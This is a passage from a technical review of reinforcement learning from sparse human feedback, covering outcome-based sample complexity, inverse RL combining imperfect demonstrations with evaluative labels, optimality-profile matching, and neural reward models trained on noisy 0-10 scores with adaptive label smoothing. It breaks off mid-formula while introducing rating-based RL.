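The simple method needs data covering every policy the planner might choose, while pessimistic methods, which assume low returns where data are scarce, need data covering only the best policy. Ren and Xie (2026) analyse a pessimistic method in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They prove that, with step rewards between 0 and 1, about C·H⁴/ε² trajectories are enough to come within ε of the best return, and that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² when C is constant. According to them, having a single label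 per episode instead of per-step rewards multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H. Noise probably explains part of this increase. Ren and Xie allow any unbiased score between 0 and H, so the error on a 100-step episode can have a standard deviation of 50, compared with at most 5 in Efroni and colleagues' model.

In online learning, the agent has to get coverage through its own exploration. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a number called coverability, which is the smallest C that a single data set could achieve for all policies at once. When coverability is bounded and returns lie between 0 and 1, the number of episodes needed grows as H³/ε², about H times as many as a comparable algorithm needs with per-step rewards.

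Their algorithm chooses its reward estimate and its policy together, because fitting the reward first can trap the agent. In their example, every episode has two steps, only the action at the second step matters, and there are two candidate reward functions:

| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, action a₁ | Step 2, action a₂ | Total with a₁ | Total with a₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
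| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent has only taken a₂, both candidates fit its scores exactly. If regression returns the false one, a₂ looks best, so the agent never tries a₁ and loses 0.01 in every episode. An agent that is also optimistic about the reward function tries a₁ because one of the remaining candidates assigns it 0.40.

### When the gap is exponential

Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which single scores are exponentially worse than step rewards. The agent chooses a direction a from a large set of unit vectors in d dimensions, and one direction v in the set is secretly the best. The average rewards are

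Step 1: (1 + a·v + bonus) / 3

Step 2: (1 − a·v) / 3

Total: (2 + bonus) / 3

The bonus is 1/3 if a = v and zero otherwise. The reward at the second step shows how close the guess was, so an agent that sees it needs only about d²/ε² episodes. But a·v cancels in the episode's total, so every wrong direction has an average score of 2/3 and the right one has 7/9. An agent that sees only the total has to try the directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with d. This doesn't contradict the polynomial results, because each direction leads to its own state. No data set can therefore cover all the policies well, and the coverability is at least as large as the number of directions.

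Good coverage may not be enough if the score isn't a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that if a judge gives 1 only when every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, learning may require on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C is constant and the transitions are deterministic. In the earlier 20-step task, if one of the two options is right at each step, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million times. Almost every attempt therefore scores 0, including those with 19 correct steps. A judge who fails any attempt with a collision uses the same kind of rule, but if many of the scored attempts avoid collisions, a learner can still use the scores to find which steps to avoid. Ren and Xie also prove that good coverage keeps the number of trajectories polynomial in H for some other rules that aren't sums. These rules must allow planning backwards step by step, and different step rewards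 must lead to noticeably different scores.

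## Combining imperfect demonstrations with sparse evaluations

A learner that explores at random may fail almost every attempt, and then its scores contain very little information. A demonstration can help even if the demonstrator makes mistakes, because it takes the learner to states that random actions seldom reach. For example, a person who steers a robot clumsily through a doorway still shows it where the doorway is. But ordinary IRL treats the clumsy steering as intended, so the learner needs other evidence about which parts of the demonstration to keep.

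*Learning from Demonstrations and Human Evaluative Feedbacks* (Araabi, Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues, 2020) combines demonstrations with a limited number of good-or-bad judgements. In its method, IRL from demonstration and human's critique (IRLDC), the teacher first gives a few demonstrations, which needn't be optimal, and the learner derives an initial policy from them. The learner then acts on its own while the teacher evaluates it. The learner treats these evaluated experiences as new demonstrations and revises its reward function by solving a single optimisation problem that allows for mistakes in the feedback.

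### A label on one action

Liu and colleagues describe IRLDC's feedback as a binary label on each state-action pair. Unlike a score for a whole trajectory, this label shows which step was good or bad, but it doesn't show how much the step mattered. If a robot arm brushes the table on one attempt and breaks a glass on another, a teacher would label both actions "bad", while a judge scoring whole attempts might give the first a 6 and the second a 2.

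In IRL, the teacher's label can serve as evidence about which action a good policy would choose, rather than as a reward. Suppose a driver turns into a smooth, empty road that leads to a dead end, and the teacher labels the turn "bad". A learner that treated this label as the reward for being on that road would learn to avoid smooth, empty roads. An IRL algorithm instead looks for rewards under which the dead end makes the turn a poor choice.

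### How labels change the reward

Maximum-likelihood IRL is a common way to fit a reward to imperfect choices. It assumes that the demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting well afterwards. If β is 0, the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows, the demonstrator picks the best action more and more reliably. The algorithm chooses the reward function that makes the demonstrated actions most probable.

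An invented example shows how labels can enter this model, although IRLDC's exact objective may differ. A delivery robot can take a dry route of five steps or a muddy route of three steps with one muddy square. Each step costs 1 point, and the mud costs an unknown m. The returns are −5 and −3 − m, so with β = 1,

P(dry) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − m))

The dry route is better if m is above 2. The teacher wants the robot to stay out of the mud but steers carelessly and takes the muddy route in two of three demonstrations. Given these demonstrations, the most likely value of m is 1.31, so the robot chooses the muddy route.

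The robot now takes the muddy route three times, and the teacher labels it "bad" each time. With only two routes, each "bad" label counts as a demonstration of the dry route. A learner can also allow for labelling errors. With an assumed error rate of 20%, the probability that the teacher labels the muddy route "bad" becomes 0.8·P(dry) + 0.2·(1 − P(dry)).

| Evidence | Fitted P(dry) | Mud penalty m |
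| --- | --- | --- |
| Three demonstrations | 33% | 1.31 |
| Demonstrations and three "bad" labels | 67% | 2.69 |
| The same, but one label is mistakenly "good" | 50% | 2.00 |
| Three "bad" labels, expecting 20% errors | 59% | 2.38 |

Three labels are enough to reverse the robot's preference, even when the learner trusts them less. One mistaken label leaves it indifferent between the routes. If there were a third route, a "bad" label would be less informative, because it would rule out one route without showing which of the other two was right.

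Without labels, a learner that knows the demonstrator is careless can only narrow down the possible reward functions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) therefore works with a set of feasible reward functions instead of a single one.

The reward function also covers states that have no feedback. Once the robot has learned a penalty for mud, it can apply it to every muddy square, while a correction to its policy alone might affect only the junction where it was made. However, the reward for gravel stays undetermined if no demonstration or evaluated attempt includes gravel.

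### When the teacher stays silent

In 2018 the same group published an earlier method, which combined IRL with what they called Bayesian policy improvement. Bǎtrîneanu (2022), in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, describes its three phases:

1. A modified form of maximum-likelihood IRL derives an initial policy from non-optimal demonstrations.
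2. The learner acts while a trainer watches and presses a key after each wrong action. If the trainer doesn't press the key, the learner assumes approval. This continues until the trainer is satisfied.
3. An extended IRL algorithm refines the reward function using the improved policy and the original demonstrations.

In this method, feedback changed the policy first and the reward function only afterwards. IRLDC revises the reward function directly.

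Counting silence as approval saves the trainer a lot of work, since a few key presses label every step the learner takes. But silence is weaker evidence than a key press. Suppose a trainer catches 60% of wrong actions and presses the key by mistake after 5% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds that an action is right:

Silence: 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4

Key press: 0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 0.08

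One key press therefore roughly cancels three silences. If the learner gave both the same weight, it would eventually rate as correct any error that the trainer missed more than half the time. Even the correct weights are valid only if each silence is independent. If the trainer can't see a certain error from where they are sitting, the learner will rate that error as more likely to be correct each time it is repeated.

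People may also tolerate one small error but react to several in a row. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns reward functions from several types of feedback, includes this behaviour in its simulated teachers. They stop the agent on the basis of an accumulated regret C, which fades over time:

C_t = ρC_(t−1) + Δ_t

Here Δ_t is the regret added at step t. With ρ = 0.9, five successive errors of size 1 bring C to 4.1. If the teacher stops the agent at that point, a method that attaches feedback to single actions would penalize only the fifth error.

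### Do evaluations make up for poor demonstrations?

Araabi and colleagues tested IRLDC on simulated navigation, simulated driving with human participants, and mobile robot navigation. They report that it learned significantly better where standard IRL failed and where feedback-only methods had high regret. High regret is expected without demonstrations because the learner has to act badly before the teacher can correct it. They also report that IRLDC worked with demonstrations and feedback of varying sparsity and quality, while other leading methods failed. Liu and colleagues object that it still needs a few demonstrations or correct feedback.

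*GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human* (2021) supports the idea with a different algorithm. It adds human feedback to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. GAIL alone did no better than the demonstrations and sometimes did worse. With human feedback, the agent performed optimally or nearly so, even when the demonstrations were suboptimal.

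Two bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology found much less benefit. Both used adversarial IRL, which resembles GAIL but also produces a reward function, and then fine-tuned that function with pairwise preferences. The task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. In Bǎtrîneanu's experiments, a program generated all the demonstrations and preferences, and the suboptimal demonstrations included some random actions:

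| Demonstrations | Preferences | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,400 | 208 |
| 20 optimal | 10 | 425 |
| 150 suboptimal | 250 | 11 |
| 500 suboptimal | 500 | 25 |
| 1,400 suboptimal | 1,400 | 108 |

With optimal demonstrations, ten preferences were enough to beat an agent that had 1,400 preferences and no demonstrations. However, adversarial IRL had reached a mean reward of almost 500 during training before it received any preferences, so the demonstrations probably accounted for nearly all of the performance. None of the seven combinations with suboptimal demonstrations came close to the reward of 208 achieved with preferences alone. On a second task, swinging a pendulum upright, the results varied too much between runs to show a difference.

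In *Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ogurlu (2024) used a better demonstrator, which averaged 474 out of a possible 500. After training on 20 or 60 of its demonstrations and then 100 or 300 preferences, the agent averaged only about 160. Adversarial IRL without the preferences seemed to do better.

One possible reason is that the fine-tuning overwrote what the reward network had learned from the demonstrations. IRLDC fits the demonstrations and feedback together, and the 2018 method reuses the original demonstrations in its last phase, so both should be less prone to this problem. The theses didn't use labels on single actions, so they don't test IRLDC directly. But their results suggest that adding feedback to poor demonstrations isn't enough by itself, and that how a method combines the two matters.

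Evaluations of whole trajectories can also supplement demonstrations. Arenz and Neumann (2016) extended maximum-entropy IRL to infer one reward function from demonstrations, pairwise preferences, star ratings and direct evaluations of the true reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) fitted a linear reward using the feature sums of two groups of demonstrations, those labelled as successes and those labelled as failures.

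### Describing the quality of a whole collection

Haug, Ovinnikov and Bykovets (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Matching of Optimality Profiles*, ask for even less detail about individual trajectories. Their judge describes how quality is distributed across a mixed collection of trajectories, but doesn't have to identify the good ones. In this description, called an optimality profile, the judge might state that half of the returns are 0, a quarter are 5 and a quarter are 10.

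The profile uses the discounted sum of future rewards from every moment in the data, not just from the start of each attempt. To explain why it uses these returns instead of immediate rewards, Haug and colleagues describe a large grid with a goal worth 10 points, a trap worth −10 and rewards of about zero everywhere else. Agents that head for the goal and agents that head for the trap both spend most of their time on squares worth about zero, so histograms of their immediate rewards look nearly the same. If γ is close to 1, the histograms of their future returns are very different.

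Counting moments also gives long attempts more weight. If four of five attempts last two steps and the fifth lasts eight, the long attempt contributes half the moments. A judge who thinks in terms of attempts would have to adjust for this.

A neural network represents the reward function, and the algorithm trains it as follows:

1. It takes a batch of trajectories, including partial ones that start midway and run to the end, and predicts their returns with the current network.
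2. It finds a cheap way to move these predictions so that their histogram matches the profile. This is called an optimal transport plan. The cost of the cheapest plan is the Wasserstein distance between the two histograms.
3. It uses the plan to give each trajectory a target return and adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the targets.

Suppose the network predicts returns of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for trajectories A, B, C and D, and the profile consists of 0, 0, 5 and 10. The optimal plan keeps the predictions in order, so A and B get a target of 0, C gets 5 and D gets 10. Haug and colleagues add some randomness to the plan for numerical stability.

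### Why matching isn't enough

The order of the targets comes from the network's own predictions. If D is actually the worst trajectory, the algorithm still gives it a target of 10, and training reinforces the mistake. There are 12 ways to assign the returns 0, 0, 5 and 10 to four trajectories, and all of them match the profile. A neural network can't represent every assignment, because it gives similar states similar rewards, but a flexible one can represent many wrong ones.

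Haug and colleagues therefore need some information about individual trajectories. They use pairs whose order is known and a few trajectories whose returns are known, and minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

c₁ · (distance from the profile) + c₂ · (penalty for misordered pairs) + c₃ · (error on known returns)

In the example, learning that D is better than A reduces the 12 assignments to 5, while learning that D's return is 10 reduces them to 3. A few exact returns can therefore rule out more assignments than the same number of comparisons, but they are harder for the judge to provide.

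### Landing a simulated spacecraft

Haug and colleagues tested the method on LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent must land a spacecraft. The true reward depends on eight features and includes a bonus of 100 points for landing and turning off the engines. The demonstrations came from agents at various stages of training. A program computed the profile from their true returns, usually as a histogram with 20 to 50 bins. The learner also typically received 10 to 50 ordered pairs and fewer than 10 known returns.

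The results depended heavily on which demonstrations were in the collection. With 20,000 time steps from 100 poor to mediocre policies, the agent learned to hover over the landing area without landing. Haug and colleagues then added three trajectories from a near-optimal policy, about 1,000 time steps, and the agent landed, turned off its engines and slightly outperformed the best demonstration. The added data was only 5% of the original collection, but it contained the behaviour that the network had failed to value correctly. The known returns may also have contributed to the improvement, because the researchers chose the trajectories with known returns by hand from near the top and bottom of the range.

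To measure the profile's contribution, they trained the network with and without it, using four known returns and either 20 or 50 ordered pairs. Without the profile, the learned rewards correlated significantly less with the true ones, so it provided information that so few pairs and returns did not. GAIL, which treats all demonstrations as examples to imitate, couldn't learn a good policy from the same mixed data.

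To test a noisy profile, they multiplied each true return by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, then computed the histogram. At the highest noise level, about one return in six changed sign. The learned reward became less accurate as the noise grew, but small amounts of noise seemed tolerable. The noise affected only the profile, so the test doesn't show what happens when the ordered pairs are wrong.

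Random errors widen a histogram of returns, and they don't average out with more data as they do in a regression on scores. If half of the true returns are 100 and half are 200, their standard deviation is 50. Multiplying them by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to about 94, and collecting a million more returns would not reduce it. The learner would then try to reproduce differences in quality that don't exist.

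### What each method still needs from the teacher

The two methods benefit from demonstrations in different ways when evaluations are scarce. In IRLDC, a demonstration is evidence about which actions the teacher prefers, and it gives the learner a reasonable starting policy. The teacher can then use the limited feedback to correct the remaining errors. This requires a teacher who can do the task at least roughly and then watch the learner practise.

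With optimality profiles, the demonstrations show the learner which states occur in good and bad attempts. As with scored trajectories, the demonstrations can come from beginners or other programs, but the LunarLander results suggest that they should include a few good attempts. The judge also has to provide the profile, some comparisons and possibly a few exact returns.

The profile may be the hardest of these to obtain. Haug and colleagues always computed it from the true reward and left how to get one from a human expert to future research. An expert could score a random sample of trajectories and draw a histogram, but the individual scores contain more information than the histogram, and a regression could use them directly. A profile is more useful when someone knows the overall distribution but not the individual scores, as when a telephone company publishes its customers' satisfaction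 ratings without recording which call each rating belongs to.

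## Neural reward models trained on noisy scores

Most methods so far that recover a reward for each step need someone to choose the features in advance. Liu and colleagues instead use a neural network that takes the state, or the state and action, and outputs a reward. They presented the method at the robotics conference IROS in October 2023.

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, so it can express only what the designer thought to measure. Suppose a robot should walk at one metre per second. If speed is a feature, a linear reward can favour going faster or slower, but not a speed in the middle. A designer who anticipates the problem can add the square of the speed as another feature, whereas a network can learn the curve from the data. Christiano and colleagues moved to neural networks for a similar reason. Earlier researchers had worked with at most four degrees of freedom and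 could assume a reward linear in hand-coded features, but the simulated robots in the 2017 paper had dozens of degrees of freedom.

This flexibility has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues' network has three layers of 256 units, and so more than 130,000 weights, but they trained it on a few hundred scores. No formula gives the best weights, and El Asri and colleagues' error bounds don't apply to it.

A network is also unreliable for behaviour unlike anything the judge has scored. If all the scored attempts are clumsy, an agent that maximises the predicted reward may soon reach states where the prediction is high only because no one has corrected it. Liu and colleagues therefore keep collecting scores while the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

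### From attempt to updated policy

Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent attempts the task with its current policy, and the program stores every step in a replay buffer.
2. At intervals, the program selects some new attempts. The judge watches a replay of each one and scores it from 0 to 10. These attempts and their scores go into a separate scoring buffer.
3. The program draws pairs of attempts from the scoring buffer and adjusts the reward network so that the attempt with the higher score gets the higher predicted return.
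4. The new network recalculates the reward for every step in the replay buffer.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC) uses these rewards to improve the policy.

In the simulations, the judge scored 5 of every 10 attempts at first. Once the agent reached about a quarter of the maximum return, the judge scored only 10 of every 100.

Step 4, relabelling stored experience, comes from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), an algorithm that learns from pairwise preferences. SAC reuses old experience, so without relabelling it would go on learning from rewards that the network no longer predicts. If an early network gave 0.8 to a movement and the current one gives it 0.1, the stored 0.8 would keep reinforcing that movement. Lee and colleagues found that relabelling significantly improved learning on a task where a four-legged robot had to walk. Christiano and colleagues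 had avoided the problem by using algorithms that discard old experience, but these need many more attempts. Relabelling up to 900,000 stored steps takes some computation but none of the judge's time.

The scoring buffer also makes better use of judges' time. The program can compare a new attempt with every earlier one, and judges can correct a score if they change their minds.

### Turning scores into pairs

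The network learns from the order of the scores, using the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choices. Let R̂(A) be the sum of the network's rewards over attempt A, without discounting. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers B to A as

P(B over A) = e^R̂(B) / (e^R̂(A) + e^R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(R̂(A) − R̂(B)))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the predicted returns are 2 for A and 3 for B, the probability that B is preferred is 73%. Over a 300-step episode, an average difference of 0.01 per step adds up to 3, which raises that probability to 95%.

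Each pair has a label μ, which is 1 if B has the higher score and 0 if A does. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −[μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)]

The slope of L with respect to the difference R̂(B) − R̂(A) is P − μ. If B has the higher score (μ = 1) and P is 0.73, the slope is −0.27, so the update widens the difference. As P approaches 1, the updates shrink toward zero.

An update raises the reward of every step in the better attempt and lowers the reward of every step in the worse one. Suppose two attempts reach for the cup in the same way, but one then hits the table. The changes to their shared steps cancel out, and the penalty falls on the collision. As in the linear methods, this requires attempts that differ in the steps that affect the score. A network also gives similar states similar rewards, so part of the penalty spreads to states near the collision.

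Using score differences removes the bias of a judge who adds a point to every score, because the extra point cancels in every pair. In the least-squares example, that bias changed the fitted weights. Stretching the scale has no effect either, because so far only the order of the scores matters. A judge whose standards drift still causes errors. If the judge gives an early attempt 6 and later gives a better attempt 5, the pair has the wrong label, and so may many other pairs that combine early and late attempts.

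With n scores there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 300 scores give

300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850

These pairs aren't independent, so they can't contain more information than the 300 scores they come from. A score on a scale from 0 to 10 with half-point steps has 21 possible values and carries at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, so 300 scores carry at most about 1,300 bits. With Miller's estimate of 1.6 to 3.9 bits per judgement, which Daniel and colleagues cite, the total falls to between 480 and 1,170 bits. That is still more than the maximum of 300 bits from 300 preferences, but far less than 150 times as much.

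Treating dependent pairs as independent can make a network overfit, meaning that it memorises its training data. This happened with a language model's reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Each prompt had 4 to 9 labelled answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, and the reward model quickly overfitted when trained on the data more than once. Pairs from one prompt are highly correlated, so developers usually average them into a single update, according to the 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converts scientists' ratings of five hypotheses into pairs and deliberately omits some of the possible pairs. Liu and colleagues can't group their pairs by prompt, because any attempt can form a pair with any other.

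### Labels that depend on the gap

When labels are exactly 0 or 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference in predicted returns grows, so the network keeps widening the difference even when the scores were 6 and 6.5 and the judge could easily have reversed them. Label smoothing replaces the 1 with a slightly smaller number. The loss is then lowest at a finite difference, because its slope, P − μ, is zero when P equals the label μ.

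Liu and colleagues make the amount of smoothing depend on the gap between the two scores:

α = 1 / (|sᵢ − sⱼ| + λ)²

smoothed label = (1 − α)μ + α/2

λ must be greater than 1, and it is set to 2 in all the experiments. For a gap of 5 points, α = 1/7² ≈ 0.02, so the better attempt's label is 1 − 0.02/2 ≈ 0.99. For a gap of half a point, α = 1/2.5² = 0.16, so the label is 0.92.

At λ = 2, α rises only to 1/4 as the gap between the scores shrinks to zero, so the label never falls below 0.875. This differs from the paper's description, in which the label approaches 0.5 when the scores are similar. A limit of 0.5 would need λ = 1, which the condition λ > 1 rules out. For an exact tie, a program can set μ to 0.5, and the formula leaves it unchanged.

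*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true probability that one option is preferable. By that standard, the labels for close scores are too confident. The table compares these labels with the probability that the higher score belongs to the better attempt. It uses the two levels of scoring noise from Liu and colleagues' experiments, ignores rounding and assumes all true gaps are equally likely before scoring.

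| Gap in scores | Smoothed label | Probability, noise variance 0.4 | Probability, noise variance 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost 0 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Smoothing therefore gives little protection where mistakes are most likely. Suppose the network correctly predicts that B is better than A by 2 points of return, so P = 0.88, but the judge scored A half a point higher. An ordinary label pulls the prediction the wrong way with strength 0.88. The smoothed label for B is 0.08, which only reduces the pull to 0.80. A label of 0.29, which matches the lower noise level in the table, would reduce it to 0.59.

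The network also can't fit all the labels exactly. If the scores are 0, 5 and 10, the label for each 5-point gap implies a difference in return of ln(97) ≈ 4.6, so the first and last attempts should differ by 9.2. But the label for the 10-point gap implies a difference of ln(287) ≈ 5.7. Training produces a compromise, so the learned returns preserve the order of the scores better than their spacing.

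*PRInTS* (2025) trains a reward model for agents that search for information. It weights each comparison in proportion to the gap between the two scores, so near-ties have almost no influence, whereas in Liu and colleagues' loss a near-tie counts as much as any other pair.

### Choosing what to score and what to compare

Before asking for scores, the program predicts the return of each new attempt. It then groups the predictions using k-means clustering, which places k centres so that each prediction is close to one of them. The judge scores the attempt nearest each centre. For example, if the predicted returns are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 30 and k is 3, the centres are 2, 11 and 30, and the judge sees one poor, one middling and one good attempt.

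This gives the judge a varied set with little computation. Unlike Daniel and colleagues' method, it does not account for how uncertain each prediction is. Two attempts that fail in completely different ways may have the same predicted return, and the judge may then see only one of them.

The program also chooses which scored attempts to compare, picking each one either at random or with a probability that increases with its score. The second option is meant to ensure that the network often sees what distinguishes good attempts. The parameter β, set to 3, controls how strongly this option favours high scores. If the probability is proportional to the score raised to the power β, as in the prioritised replay method that inspired this option, an attempt with a score of 8 is 64 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 2. An attempt that got a high score by mistake would also be picked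 often.

Liu and colleagues tested this rule with noisy scores on two tasks. It clearly outperformed both choosing pairs at random and PEBBLE's rule, which picks the pairs whose outcome the network predicts with the least confidence. PEBBLE's rule works well when the judge makes no mistakes. Noise probably affects it more because the pairs it picks tend to be near-ties, which a noisy judge is most likely to misorder.

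### Four simulated tasks

The main experiments used two walking tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, and two robot arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. Episodes had 300 steps, or 250 in the sweeping task. A scripted judge converted the true return linearly into a score from 0 to 10. This judge adds up rewards exactly as the model assumes, so the experiments don't show what happens when a person judges differently.

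Liu and colleagues compared their score-based method with SAC trained on the true reward and with PEBBLE, which received more than three times as many answers from its judge. Over three runs per task, their method matched or outperformed PEBBLE on all four tasks. It learned more slowly than SAC with the true reward because it had to learn the reward first, but eventually reached the same performance.

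The learned rewards also resembled the true ones. With 250 scores for HalfCheetah and 500 for the button task, the predicted returns of good and bad attempts correlated strongly with the true returns. After rescaling, the predicted rewards for individual steps within an episode also matched the true rewards well. One score per episode was therefore enough to identify good and bad steps, at least in simulations with a consistent judge.

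An agent can also learn a style of movement from scores. In another button-pressing simulation, one scripted judge gave higher scores when the arm came down from above and pressed with the tip of its gripper, while another gave higher scores when it pressed with the side. The agent learned the higher-scoring movement in each case.

### Does scoring need less of the judge's time?

The claim that scores require less feedback depends on whether one counts answers, as Liu and colleagues do, or steps watched. The judge watches 300 steps to give one score and two 50-step clips to give PEBBLE one label, so three labels take as much watching as one score. A judge who gives slightly more than three times as many labels as scores therefore watches only slightly more. In the sweeping task, where episodes last 250 steps, 2.5 labels take as much watching as one score.

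The clips in the arm tasks may have been even shorter. Liu and colleagues say they used 50-step clips, but also that they copied PEBBLE's settings from the *B-Pref* benchmark (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which uses 50 steps for walking tasks and 25 for arm tasks. With 25-step clips, six labels would take as much watching as one score, and PEBBLE's judge could have watched only about half as much.

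On the other hand, PEBBLE could use up to 10,000 or 20,000 labels on the benchmark's arm tasks. Each label compares two 25-step clips, so a person would have to watch 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Liu and colleagues' noise tests on the button task used at most 1,000 scores, or 300,000 steps. PEBBLE may not need its full budget of labels, but scoring may still save time on these tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also noticed that the number of answers is a poor measure of human effort. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had shown people whole trajectories, but needed less than ten times as much human time. Their clips were so short that deciding and responding took a large share of the time, so asking for fewer answers could save effort even if the judge watches just as much.

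The effort per answer matters as well. Lee, Smith and Abbeel chose preferences for PEBBLE because they considered it difficult for people to score behaviour reliably. Liu and colleagues reply that short clips can be ambiguous and that having to pick a winner can be a burden. PEBBLE lets the judge call two clips equal, which weakens the second objection. Experiments with scripted judges can't settle whether scores or preferences are easier to give, because a script answers without effort.

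In the noise tests, the judge scored up to 400 of 2,000 HalfCheetah episodes and up to 1,000 of 3,000 button-pressing episodes. Both shares are much larger than in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, where people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

### How much noise the method tolerates

To imitate an imperfect person, Liu and colleagues added random errors to the scripted scores and rounded the results to the nearest half point. The errors had variances of 0.4 and 0.8, or standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.9 points. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the noisy scores preserved the true order. When there are no ties, this correlation equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlations were about 0.8 and 0.65, so about 10% and 17% of the pairs were in the wrong order, ignoring ties.

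They trained the network with ordinary labels, with fixed smoothing at α = 0.05 and with adaptive smoothing:

| Noise variance | HalfCheetah | Button pressing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Adaptive smoothing best | Adaptive smoothing best |
| 0.8 | No advantage over ordinary labels | Adaptive smoothing best |

At the lower noise level, adaptive smoothing did only slightly worse than with perfect scores. At the higher level, it had no advantage for HalfCheetah, which is surprising because protection against errors should matter more there. Liu and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah is a relatively simple task. With three runs per condition, chance could also explain some of the differences.

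The comparison doesn't show that adapting to the gap caused the improvement. A fixed α of 0.05 gives every pair a label of 0.975, while adaptive smoothing gives lower labels, and so smooths more heavily, for all gaps below about 2.5 points. A larger fixed α might have worked just as well.

Other researchers have had mixed results with fixed smoothing. On the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues had a scripted judge give the wrong answer 10% of the time. PEBBLE often performed poorly with this judge, and smoothing the labels to 0.95 and 0.05 helped only marginally on a walking task. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), by contrast, reports that smoothing significantly improved reward models for text.

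Liu and colleagues' agents coped better than PEBBLE, probably because the errors were of a different kind, although both had about 10% of pairs in the wrong order. When noise affects the scores, nearly all the misordered pairs are attempts of similar quality, and confusing those does little harm. Random errors with a variance of 0.4 would almost never reverse a true gap of five points. The benchmark's judge, however, was as likely to rank a terrible clip above an excellent one as to confuse two mediocre clips.

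Judges make mistakes on close comparisons, but they also slip when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slips by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however large the difference, so the predicted probability of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%. Adaptive smoothing instead treats labels from large score gaps as almost certainly right. If a judge types 1 instead of 10, pairing that attempt with high-scoring ones produces wrong labels that are among the most confident in the data.

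Later methods address reversed labels more directly. *RIME* (2024) assumes that some labels are reversed. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that Bradley–Terry reward models degrade when more than 10% of labels are wrong, and that people disagree with one another about 25% of the time. Its method summarises all the preferred trajectories together, rather than fitting individual pairs, and rewards behaviour that resembles the summary, so a single wrong label has less influence.

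### Scoring with reference trajectories

Liu and colleagues also tried the method with people on the button-pressing task. Their scoring interface shows each new attempt beside four earlier ones and their scores. Two have the predicted returns closest to that of the new attempt, and two have the most similar paths through space according to dynamic time warping, which can match movements made at different speeds. Users can revise the scores of these earlier attempts, skip attempts they find hard to judge and decide when to switch to less frequent scoring.

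The references could reduce drift, because a user who has become stricter can see the older scores and correct them. But they could also pass the network's mistakes on to the user. If the network overrates a new attempt, the interface will show it beside attempts that probably have high scores, which may lead the user to give it a higher score. Replaying the references takes time too, since a user who replayed all four would watch 1,500 steps for one score instead of 300.

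The finding that about three hundred scores were enough comes from this test. The paper mentions two users in one place and four in another, and either is too few to show how the method would work for people in general. The experiment also had no group that scored without references, so studies of how consistently people score behaviour are better evidence on whether such an interface helps.

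## Rating-based reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues collected scores from 0 to 10 but trained their network mainly on the order of those scores, so a judge may not need such a fine scale. In rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), the judge puts each short clip into one of a few ordered classes, such as bad, neutral and good. White, Wu and colleagues first circulated the method in 2023 and presented it at the 2024 AAAI conference in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

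"Rating-based Reinforcement Learning" mainly criticizes pairwise preferences because they don't let the judge say that both clips are bad. An agent trained on preferences may therefore settle on poor behaviour that is only better than its other attempts. Rating each clip separately lets the judge call both bad.

### From a predicted return to a rating

As in Liu and colleagues' method, a neural network predicts rewards, which add up to a predicted return R̂ for each clip, this time with discounting. To compare returns with ratings, White and colleagues first rescale them so that the lowest predicted return among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

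R̃ = (R̂ − lowest R̂) / (highest R̂ − lowest R̂)

Predicted returns of −4, 1 and 6, for example, become 0, 0.5 and 1. Boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂, …, bₙ = 1 divide this range into n classes, and class i runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁. The model gives the probability that the judge puts a clip in class i as

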